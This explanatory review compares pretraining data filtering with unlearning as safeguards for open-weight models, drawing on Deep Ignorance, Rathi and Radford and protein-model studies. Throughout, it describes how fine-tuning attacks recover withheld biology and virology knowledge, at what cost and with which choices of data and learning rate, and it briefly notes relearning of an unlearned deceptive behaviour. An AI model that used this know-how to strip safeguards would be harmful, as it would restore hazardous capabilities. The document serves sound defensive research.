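- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) attacked Zephyr 7B, another open-weight model, with up to 60 examples. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio reached 63% with NPO alone, but only 36% when the developer added a defence called BECON.
- *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed a deceptive behaviour from the QwQ model, with an extra training term that anticipates relearning. After an attack with 10 training pairs, the behaviour appeared in about 4% of tests. With 25 pairs, it appeared in about 85%.
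- *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used 200 steps with 8 examples each. None of the methods it tested withstood the attack, including its own, K-FADE.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attackers who had only retain data, only forget data, or both. Some models looked robust against retain data alone but recovered most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had forget data. Fine-tuning on harmless retain data can therefore expose a weak method, but passing that test is little evidence that a method would resist an attacker who also has forget data.

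Rosati and colleagues designed SpecDef to make fine-tuning itself fail. It greatly enlarges certain values in a few of the model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. The loss then changes so sharply with the weights that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. When the values were enlarged enough, this happened at every learning rate they tried. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, using an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing fine-tuning down.

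In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed gradient-based unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and concluded that none achieves true forgetting. They define true forgetting as matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, which is the model that perfect filtering would produce.

### What unlearning offers that filtering does not

Unlearning takes the developer far less computation than pretraining. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages of forget text and up to 1,600 of general text, each at most 512 tokens long. By the rule of thumb for training computation, one pass over all of it with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.08 exaFLOPs, or roughly four minutes on one H100. Some methods need several times that, and TAR needs much more because it simulates attacks throughout training. Even so, these methods need only a tiny fraction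 of the 15,600 H100-hours that O'Brien and colleagues used for one pretraining run.

Unlearning also works on models that already exist. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't control what that model was pretrained on. A developer may also discover only after pretraining that a subject is dangerous, or that a filter missed something. Filtering would then require pretraining again. With unlearning, the developer can keep the full model for vetted users and publish an altered copy, without paying for two pretraining runs.

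A developer who controls the weights can also redo unlearning easily, by storing K-FADE's change to the weights and adding it again later. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, adding it to models after fine-tuning lowered their WMDP-Bio scores again, even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set itself. That would make it easy to unlearn again after each customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues proposed for closed models.

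## What did the largest filtering experiment find?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model never trained on the hazardous text would resist fine-tuning longer than one that had unlearned it. They released their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Other open studies of filtering from that period used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The closest of them, by Lee and colleagues, used models with up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 fine-tuning steps. O'Brien's team used models with 6.9 billion parameters and about 10,000 fine-tuning steps. After fine-tuning, the filtered models had learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered one.

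### The models and the filters

The team trained every model with the same architecture and settings, first on 500 billion tokens of English web pages and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing text. Only the data differed, so any gap in knowledge should come from the filtering, apart from chance variation between training runs. Half of the annealing text was web pages and another 23% was scientific papers, which is more science than in the comparable recipe for OLMo 2, another open model. The team included the extra science partly to raise the unfiltered baseline's score on WMDP-Bio, so that there would be a clear effect to measure.

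Both filters flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms typical of papers on the withheld subject. The strong filter removed every flagged document from both the pretraining and annealing data. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it used a small classifier to choose some flagged documents to keep.

The strong and weak filters removed the same 8.42% of pretraining documents. In annealing, the strong filter removed 9.36% and the weak one 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice to match the baseline's total of 550 billion tokens.

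For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. They chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the strongest available method. They left out TAR, which they considered compute-intensive and delicate. The experiment therefore compares filtering with two closely related post-hoc methods, and it predates the more durable unlearning methods of 2026.

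### Scores before the attack

The model card that EleutherAI published with the models gives their scores before any fine-tuning. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
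| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

Based on this table alone, someone might well choose circuit breaking as a safeguard. Both circuit-broken models scored lower than both filtered models on the multiple-choice test, where a lower score is better, and one of them tied with the strong-filter model on the cloze test.

On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 percentage points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The team describes the filtered models as nearly at chance, which fits only the cloze result.

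The weak filter's slightly lower multiple-choice score is probably noise. O'Brien and colleagues report the strong filter's score as 35.4% in one table and 34.7% in another, so a difference of about a point between two models means little.

A model whose general ability is damaged can resist fine-tuning just because it learns badly, as TAR's results suggested. The filtered models don't have that problem. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. The weakly filtered model's higher average score comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, so it isn't evidence that filtering makes a model better overall.

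The team also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The model scored 38.0% on the multiple-choice test and 29.4% on the cloze test, more than half of the reduction achieved by the strong filter. The published fine-tuning tests do not include this model, so they don't show whether removing a ninth as much text would provide a similar share of the strong filter's resistance to fine-tuning.

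### The fine-tuning attack

The attack fine-tuned the model on two passes through the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues collected, so its second 5,000 steps repeated the text of the first 5,000. The 305 million tokens in the headline result therefore contain about 150 million tokens of distinct text.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attack both by updating all the weights and with LoRA. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack more effective.

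The paper shows the scores during and after the attack as curves and does not print the values. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues describe what happened:

- All the models improved on WMDP-Bio, including the unfiltered one.
- The circuit-broken model was back at the baseline's level after a small amount of fine-tuning.
- The filtered models improved too, but were still "noticeably worse" than the baseline at the end.

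Before the attack, circuit breaking had produced the lowest multiple-choice scores. That advantage disappeared early in the attack, and the filtered models ended with lower scores than the circuit-broken ones.

The filtered models stayed behind the unfiltered model on both kinds of question. This agreement is useful because each test has its own weaknesses. For example, the cloze test is so hard for models of this size that even the unfiltered model began only 11 points above chance, which makes partial recovery hard to detect.

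### Fine-tuning on harmless text

O'Brien's team repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. This attack is easier to carry out because it needs no specialist text.

The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly stopped working.

The filtered models serve as a control for the circuit-broken ones. If WikiText had taught the models much of the biology in the test, the filtered models would have improved too. They did not, so the circuit-broken models must have regained their scores from knowledge already in their weights.

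This may be the study's most important result for developers. A company that releases a circuit-broken model has to expect that some customers will unknowingly remove the safeguard. The filtered models did not have this weakness when fine-tuned on WikiText. However, WikiText is general prose, and the experiment does not show what would happen if a user fine-tuned a filtered model on harmless but related material, such as ordinary medical or microbiology papers.

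### The exception

The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except the attack on their activations, the signals inside the model. The team searched for a single disturbance to the activations that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then used it on the real test. The attack worked on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better on multiple choice, which is unsurprising because its training includes similar disturbances.

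The team suspected that the attack relied on general tricks for choosing between options. Results on the easily guessed questions, which the stricter test leaves out, give some support to this. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on them and the weakly filtered one 57%, so both could use such tricks even without the withheld knowledge.

A less reassuring possible explanation is that the filtered models kept some of the biology and the disturbance helped them use it. Their multiple-choice scores were well above chance before any attack. In a set of labelled documents, the list of technical terms caught 98% of those on the withheld subject, but the team did not measure how much the filter missed in the actual training data. The cloze result is evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive, because a model might recognise a correct answer when shown the alternatives but not rate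 it as likely without them.

### What the 10,000 steps mean

The test ended after 10,000 steps, before the filtered models had caught up. The experiment therefore shows only that full recovery with this attack would take more than 10,000 steps, if it is possible at all.

Later accounts have misread the number in both directions. Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the amount of training needed for full recovery, which makes the filter look weaker than the experiment found. The University of Oxford's press announcement (2025) described filtering as "surviving" 10,000 steps and quoted Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the models' scores rose during the attack, so they did acquire some of the withheld knowledge.

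The word "resistant" adds to the confusion. In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant if performance on WMDP-Bio stays below the baseline after tampering. A filtered model that climbed from 35% to 42% on the multiple-choice test would meet this definition despite regaining nearly everything the filter removed. The definition also doesn't specify which model's score is the baseline. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned, so a filtered model could score above the original unfiltered model but below its fine-tuned version. O'Brien wrote in a summary at the time that the final scores were "well below" the baseline, which suggests that a substantial gap remained.

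The claim that filtering is more than ten times as durable as other safeguards depends on the same 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning had undone earlier methods within several hundred steps at most. The true ratio for this attack could be much larger, because the filtered models had not reached the baseline when the test stopped. But the earlier figures come from different models, text and batch sizes, and the ratio is smaller when measured in examples instead of steps. O'Brien's attack processed about 160,000 examples, including repeats, while the largest previous attacks in the team's own comparison processed at most 64,000.

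Surviving a fine-tuning test of fixed length is weak evidence that a safeguard is durable. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences that try to keep a model refusing harmful requests. They applied each defence to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. Most of the defences delayed the attack but did not stop it. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

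Those models already had the abilities the attacker wanted, so the result doesn't show how quickly a filtered model would learn a subject it had never read about. It does show why the point at which a test ends is arbitrary. Zloczower and colleagues cite a proposal by Carlini and colleagues that anyone testing a defence should double the length of the attack and check that it does not become more successful. *Deep Ignorance* does not include this check at 20,000 steps.

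However, training for longer may help an attacker less here than it does against refusals. After 5,000 steps, the attacker had used every passage once and was repeating them. More steps on the same papers would mean a third and fourth pass, which usually teach a model less than new text. An attacker trying to close the gap would probably do better with more papers or better ones.

Better text could make fine-tuning much more effective. *Bergson* (2026) introduces software for tracing a model's performance back to its training data. In the paper, researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the same papers, then removed the 10% of tokens that the software rated most influential and trained the model again. This raised the loss on the biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. A small part of the text therefore accounted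 for much of what the model learned, so the total number of tokens is a poor guide to how much useful text an attacker needs. However, the software had access to the test questions when it rated the tokens, and an attacker would have no equally precise way to choose text.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that he is "somewhat worried" that the paper gave too favourable a picture of filtering. He thinks it should have stressed more that filtering is not a complete defence, since attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing text or supply it in the prompt. He does not withdraw any of the measurements, but he worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution by itself.

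### How far the result reaches

A stronger attack may have been possible. The paper reports a single learning rate for both kinds of fine-tuning, although they often work best at different rates, and the learning rate mattered a great deal in Rosati and colleagues' tests. The published curves also average the two kinds, so they do not show whether one came closer to the baseline than the other.

The filter, the attack and the test all relied on the same collection of papers. This helped both the attacker and the filter, because the team had used a language model to extract the filter's list of technical terms from 15,231 of those papers. A developer who wanted to exclude some other dangerous subject might have no such collection. The two advantages have opposite effects on the result, and the experiment gives no way to tell which was larger.

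The unfiltered model also didn't know very much, because the team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Filtering would remove more knowledge from a model trained on far more text, so an attacker would have to teach it more to match its unfiltered version. But that model would also know more general biology, which could make the missing material easier to learn. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

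None of the models had instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. EleutherAI warns that they do not follow users' instructions and often repeat themselves. The scores therefore measure which facts a model could recognise or rate as likely, not whether an attacker would get a model that could explain a procedure, answer follow-up questions or find a mistake in a plan. Open-weight developers usually release assistants, and the extra training could make the filtering more or less resistant to fine-tuning.

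The team filtered only biology, and their side experiment suggests that the result does not extend to every kind of unwanted behaviour. They took two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They then fine-tuned both on 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and answers for five passes. The filtered model resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better on average. It was much easier to manipulate with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

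O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small share of its training documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which a model can display without any special information. Both of their experiments fit this hypothesis, though the second used small models.

Finally, every fine-tuning result for biology comes from models of one size. The computing contract for the project's pretraining runs was $476,000, and training the whole set of models at several sizes would have cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of how durability changes with model size to later work.

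## How large is filtering's advantage, and does it grow with model size?

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning at six model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing the filtering took 1.5 to 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning, depending on the filtering method. Their headline figure of tenfold is for the most thorough method, which removes individual tokens. Filtering out whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as unlearning.

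### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and withheld medicine. They defined medicine as knowledge useful in a clinic, including symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, and tried to keep the rest of biology. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, from about 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 36 billion for the largest. This ratio is roughly compute-optimal, meaning it gives the best performance for a given amount of computation.

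Each size had an unfiltered baseline and three filtered versions:

- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page but leaves the medical tokens out of the loss, so the model gets no practice at predicting them. It still reads them as context for other words.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads it.

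Document filtering removes some non-medical text and leaves some medical text in. The classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. About 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens, so at least 59% of all documents contained some and stayed in the training data. In at least 19% of all documents, more than a tenth of the text was medical, yet the documents were not removed.

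Answers from the largest models, after some chatbot training, illustrate the difference. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave an answer about food poisoning that wrongly included *Salmonella* and *E. coli* among the causes. The loss-masked model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The token-removal model's answer described botulism as a new cell formed by cell division.

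### How much the models knew before the attack

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. This is roughly the inverse of Roland and colleagues' compute ratio. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

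In a compute-optimal series, parameters and training tokens grow together, so compute grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion ÷ √30, or roughly 330 million, parameters. For token removal, the 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to rest on extending the baseline's trend to models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

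The slowdown grew with model size under every kind of filtering, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. But it was measured on models that nobody had attacked, so it doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much of any resource. The attacker starts with a model already trained on English and a good deal of science, and has to train it only on what is missing.

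### How long the models held out

Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until it predicted other PubMed text as well as the unfiltered baseline of the same size. They tried several learning rates and used the one that reached this level in the fewest steps. For comparison, they also attacked models that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on text it is meant to forget.

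At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the least fine-tuning. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

Before the attack, the RMU model appeared to have by far the least medical knowledge. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, close to the 11.5 a model would get by treating all the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely. The token-removal model's loss was about a third as high. But the RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually throughout the attack. The steep drop fits the earlier evidence that RMU leaves much of the knowledge in the weights.

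A model's initial loss is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to fine-tuning. Even among the filtered models, token removal produced more than 200 times the slowdown of document filtering but took only about 9 times as much fine-tuning to overcome.

The gap between loss masking and token removal may come from what each model read. Neither was trained to predict medical tokens, but the loss-masked model still read them in context and could learn something about what they meant. Rathi and Radford had anticipated this risk when they designed the two versions. Removing tokens leaves holes in the text, although the models still did about as well as the baseline on subjects outside biology and medicine.

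Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller benefit when they repeated the comparison between document filtering and token removal. Token removal required 1.26 times as many fine-tuning tokens as document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as many at 1 billion. The advantage seems to grow with size, but 2.16 is far below the roughly ninefold difference that Rathi and Radford found at 1.8 billion. Glarou and Jaggi chose how many tokens to remove so that the models' general performance stayed comparable with that of their own method. This choice may have made their token filter less thorough.

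### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of document filtering's advantage differ partly because they compare different things. Rathi and Radford's figure of 1.5 is the ratio between two completed recoveries under the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of more than ten compares an unfinished recovery with attacks in other studies. But circuit breaking failed early in O'Brien and colleagues' own attack, which is hard to reconcile with an advantage of only 1.5.

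A third experiment, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), helps narrow down the causes. It used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia with biology withheld. The researchers mainly studied another way of removing knowledge, but they also attacked models protected by RMU or document filtering by fine-tuning them on biology. The RMU model matched the unfiltered baseline within 50 steps, after at most 13 million tokens. The filtered model took 325 steps and 85 million tokens, about 6.5 times as many.

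| | Rathi and Radford | Shilov and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.8 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | About 20 | About 15 | About 80 |
| Pretraining text | Educational web pages | Wikipedia | Web pages, then a mix with scientific papers |
| Attack text | PubMed papers | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Biology papers |
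| Measure of recovery | Loss on PubMed papers | Loss on Wikipedia biology | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
| Unlearning method | RMU | RMU | Circuit breaking |
| Advantage of document filtering | 1.5 times | 6.5 times | More than 10 times, recovery incomplete |

Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, used RMU, and trained a small model for a short time, yet they found an advantage of 6.5. Those four features therefore cannot explain the low figure of 1.5, even together. Some of them may still contribute to the gap between Rathi and Radford's result and O'Brien's.

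Filtering's advantage over RMU probably grows with model size. It did in Rathi and Radford's series, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters should show an advantage above 1.5. But the same trend implies an advantage below 1.5 for a model as small as the one Shilov and colleagues used, so something else must have raised theirs.

Longer training could matter because it gives the unfiltered model more time to pull ahead of the filtered one. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the damage from filtering was still growing when pretraining stopped. O'Brien's models trained on four times as many tokens per parameter as Rathi and Radford's, so the attacker may have had more to restore. None of these studies tested the effect directly by attacking two models that differed only in training length.

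The choice between RMU and circuit breaking looks less important, since the two failed equally quickly at the highest learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' tests. How a developer applies RMU may matter more. Rathi and Radford ran it for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the loss on medical text began to level off, and used old books from Project Gutenberg as the text to preserve. These choices may have damaged the models' handling of scientific prose in general, which would give an attacker more to repair and make filtering look weaker by comparison.

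Filter quality has the clearest effect, because Rathi and Radford varied it while keeping the model size and the attack the same. Going from document filtering to token removal raised the advantage over RMU from 1.5 to 13. Their document classifier was set to balance missed documents against false alarms, whereas O'Brien's team preferred to remove too much. Shilov and colleagues point out that only 44% of what the O'Brien team's biology filter flagged was relevant. A filter that misses less should leave the attacker with more to teach the model.

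However, filter quality doesn't explain the result on Wikipedia. That filter used a single topic label per article, so it left in any biology that appeared in articles with other labels. When Shilov and colleagues also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the attack took 92 million tokens instead of 85 million, an increase of only 8%.

The difference between Shilov's result and Rathi and Radford's more likely comes from how closely the pretraining, attack and test texts matched. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for all three. The filtered model had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles, so to catch up with the baseline it had to learn biology. This took 85 million tokens, more than 60% of the biology text that the filter had withheld.

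Rathi and Radford's baseline learned medicine from web pages but was tested on PubMed papers. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model both some medicine and how such papers are written, and the baseline had seen much less of that style. A document-filtered model could therefore reach the baseline's loss partly by picking up the style, while knowing less medicine. This would make document filtering look easy to undo. It would matter less for token removal, where the initial gap was too large for style to make up.

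The token counts fit this account. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which followed Rathi and Radford's procedure, a document-filtered model with 224 million parameters recovered after about 120,000 tokens. Shilov's model, almost the same size, needed about 700 times as many. Part of that difference comes from batch size, because each of Shilov's steps used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice the other attack's total. None of these studies tested how much the mismatch in style contributed. A researcher could measure this by testing Rathi and Radford's models on medical exam questions during the attack. Rathi and Radford gave the exams only before the attack, when all the filtered models scored near chance on two of the exams.

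The attacks also differed in strength. Rathi and Radford's best learning rate for their largest model was 0.0005, while O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002 for all of theirs. The batches were similar in size, at about 41,000 and 33,000 tokens. Learning rates don't transfer exactly between models with different designs, but a 25-fold difference suggests that O'Brien's attack was slower than it had to be. A faster attack might have overcome both the filtered models' resistance and circuit breaking sooner, so its effect on the ratio is hard to predict.

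The data show that better filtering increases the advantage, and that the advantage isn't necessarily small with small models, short training, RMU or loss-based tests. We can't tell from them how much of the remaining difference comes from the style of the text, the learning rate or the length of training. For document filtering, "several times" seems a safer summary of the advantage over ordinary unlearning than either "1.5 times" or "more than ten".

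### Do larger filtered models resist for longer?

Rathi and Radford found that, for every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining compute. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share, and noted that this contradicted Rathi and Radford. But the two groups scaled pretraining differently, which affects the share even if the attacker's task stays the same.

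Rathi and Radford increased pretraining tokens in proportion to model size, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as many as their smallest. If both had needed the same amount of fine-tuning, fine-tuning as a share of pretraining would have fallen about 30-fold. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so in their study the share could change only if the amount of fine-tuning did.

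Fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens can show opposite trends in two series of models, even if the fine-tuning needed for recovery grows with model size at the same rate in both. Suppose it doubles whenever the model becomes four times as large. In a series like Rathi and Radford's, the pretraining tokens would quadruple, so the share would halve. In a series like Maiwald's, the pretraining tokens would stay the same, so the share would double.

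The next table compares the two designs in tokens. The text models are Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, which were also compute-optimal. The token counts for the protein models follow from the compute Maiwald and colleagues report for matching the baseline at filling in hidden amino acids in the group of bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens to recover | Share |
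|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 113 million parameters | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Text, 1 billion parameters | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Protein, 150 million parameters | 315 billion | 260 to 390 million | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Protein, 650 million parameters | 315 billion | 920 million to 1.05 billion | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| Protein, 3 billion parameters | 315 billion | 790 million to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% |

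For the text models, the share fell about twelvefold, but the number of tokens barely changed. The share fell almost entirely because the larger model was pretrained for longer.

For the protein models, the number of tokens clearly rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the ranges overlap, so on this measure the share may not have risen at all. Results on predicting the effects of mutations give some further support for an increase, since the 650-million-parameter model first matched its baseline at step 1,000 and the 3-billion-parameter model at step 1,500. This is weak evidence, because those steps are only one test apart and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

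Study design is probably not the whole explanation, because the number of tokens rose in the protein series and stayed flat in the text series. Larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning, which helps the attacker, but filtering also leaves them further behind their baselines, which gives the attacker more to restore. Maiwald and colleagues expected the faster learning to matter more, but in their models the larger gap did. In Glarou and Jaggi's text models, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

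Training every model on the same number of tokens may have strengthened the effect of model size on the gap. The smallest protein model had 8 million parameters and trained on 315 billion tokens, or about 39,000 per parameter. That was far more data than it could absorb, so even the unfiltered version did poorly on viral proteins and filtering had little ability to remove. The 3-billion-parameter model had about 105 tokens per parameter and the capacity to learn much more from the viral sequences. In a compute-optimal series, small models have little data as well as little capacity.

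Roland and colleagues tested compute-optimal text models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Under a fixed attack of about 500,000 tokens, larger filtered models recovered less of the withheld subject relative to their baselines.

This is compatible with the falling share in Rathi and Radford's results. The amount of text on each withheld subject grew with the rest of Roland's pretraining data. The attacker's 500,000 tokens would have been about a fifth of the text on the subject that the smallest baseline was trained on, but about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues attribute part of the trend to this shrinking proportion. They also suggest that a small baseline's performance on any subject comes mostly from general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while a larger baseline gains more from text on the subject itself. They trained only one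 model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so the upper end of the trend is less certain.

An attacker needs enough computation and enough text, whatever share of pretraining these amount to. The computation needed rose with model size in both series in the table, because larger models take more computation to process each token. It rose about sevenfold for the text models and at least thirtyfold for the protein models. The amount of text needed rose only for the protein models. If the flat trend in text models continued, attacking a larger filtered model would take more computation but no more papers. O'Brien and colleagues place more of their hope in the scarcity of good papers than in the computation required.

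None of these series goes beyond 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing research that found the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of the documents a filter misses, a filter accurate enough for a model with 1 billion parameters may not be accurate enough for one with 100 billion.

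## Where has fine-tuning undone filtering cheaply?

The clearest case is protein language models, where fine-tuning with less than $80 of compute restored what filtering had removed. Studies of genome models suggest something similar, but the evidence is weaker. Filtering has also given little lasting protection when developers used it to change a model's behavior rather than its knowledge.

### The protein experiment

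In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the only one of these biological studies that trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein language models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their data came from UniRef50, a public database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group. Some models trained on all of the roughly 49.5 million sequences. Others trained with one of four sets left out, each containing the one before it:

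- proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences)
- proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi (0.26%)
- proteins from all viruses (0.88%)
- proteins from all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%)

At 3 billion parameters, they tested only the two widest filters.

They tested every model in three ways. In masked language modelling, which is also how the models train, the model predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. In mutation-effect prediction, the model ranks mutations by how well the altered protein should work, and researchers compare the ranking with laboratory measurements, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement. In contact prediction, a simple formula uses the model's internal signals to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

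Filtering lowered the models' performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, leaving out all viruses lowered the average mutation score on viral proteins by 0.124 and the precision of contact prediction by 2.8 percentage points.

The damage varied widely between virus families, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss on viral proteins in the largest model. They were also the only family where the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. Across nine sets of experiments on the influenza family, the average score fell by just 0.018, so the filter had achieved almost nothing there on this test even before anyone attacked the model. A filter can only remove what the unfiltered model would have learned, and the unfiltered models did best on retroviruses.

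### What it cost to restore the performance

The attack fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the 434,907 viral sequences that the third filter had removed. It ran for 5,000 steps, or 1.31 billion tokens (a token is usually one amino acid). The table shows how much fine-tuning the models needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The masked-modelling column covers proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover at 650 million parameters.

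| Parameters | Masked language modelling | Mutation-effect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs ($1 to $1.50) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs ($14 to $15) | 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs ($2 to $4) |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs ($47 to $79) | 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs ($16 to $23) |

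The lowest mutation figures are weak evidence that fine-tuning easily undoes filtering. In models of up to 150 million parameters, filtering had no statistically detectable effect on mutation prediction, so the attacker had almost nothing to restore.

Contact prediction also recovered. After the full attack, the filtered models predicted viral contacts at least as precisely as the unfiltered models in 44 of 45 comparisons across model sizes and types of contact.

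The attack also made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, its loss on them had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 by the time viral performance recovered. This was a larger change than filtering had caused, but much smaller than the 0.36 to 0.44 gap that the attack closed on viral proteins, and it would matter little to someone interested only in viruses.

These prices are low mainly because the models are cheap to train. At the same rates, pretraining the largest one from scratch would cost about $19,000. The fine-tuning was not especially efficient. If viral proteins are about as long as others, the unfiltered model processed roughly 2.8 billion tokens of them during pretraining, and the attacker needed between a quarter and a half of that amount. Even a quarter is more than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' whole attack on their text models, although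 an amino acid and a piece of a word are not equivalent units. The protein result is therefore compatible with the idea that an attacker has to train a filtered model a lot, but it shows that a lot of training can cost very little.

Longer pretraining might have made the filtering somewhat harder to undo. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when Maiwald's team stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. ESM-2 models are also relatively poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering would remove more capability from a better model.

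### How much of the missing data does an attacker need?

Because retroviruses accounted for so much of the lost performance, Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the recovery also depended on them. They removed the 12,703 retroviral sequences from the fine-tuning data and repeated the attack. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the models' performance on the other viruses recovered with about as much fine-tuning as before, so an attacker does not need the complete set of excluded sequences.

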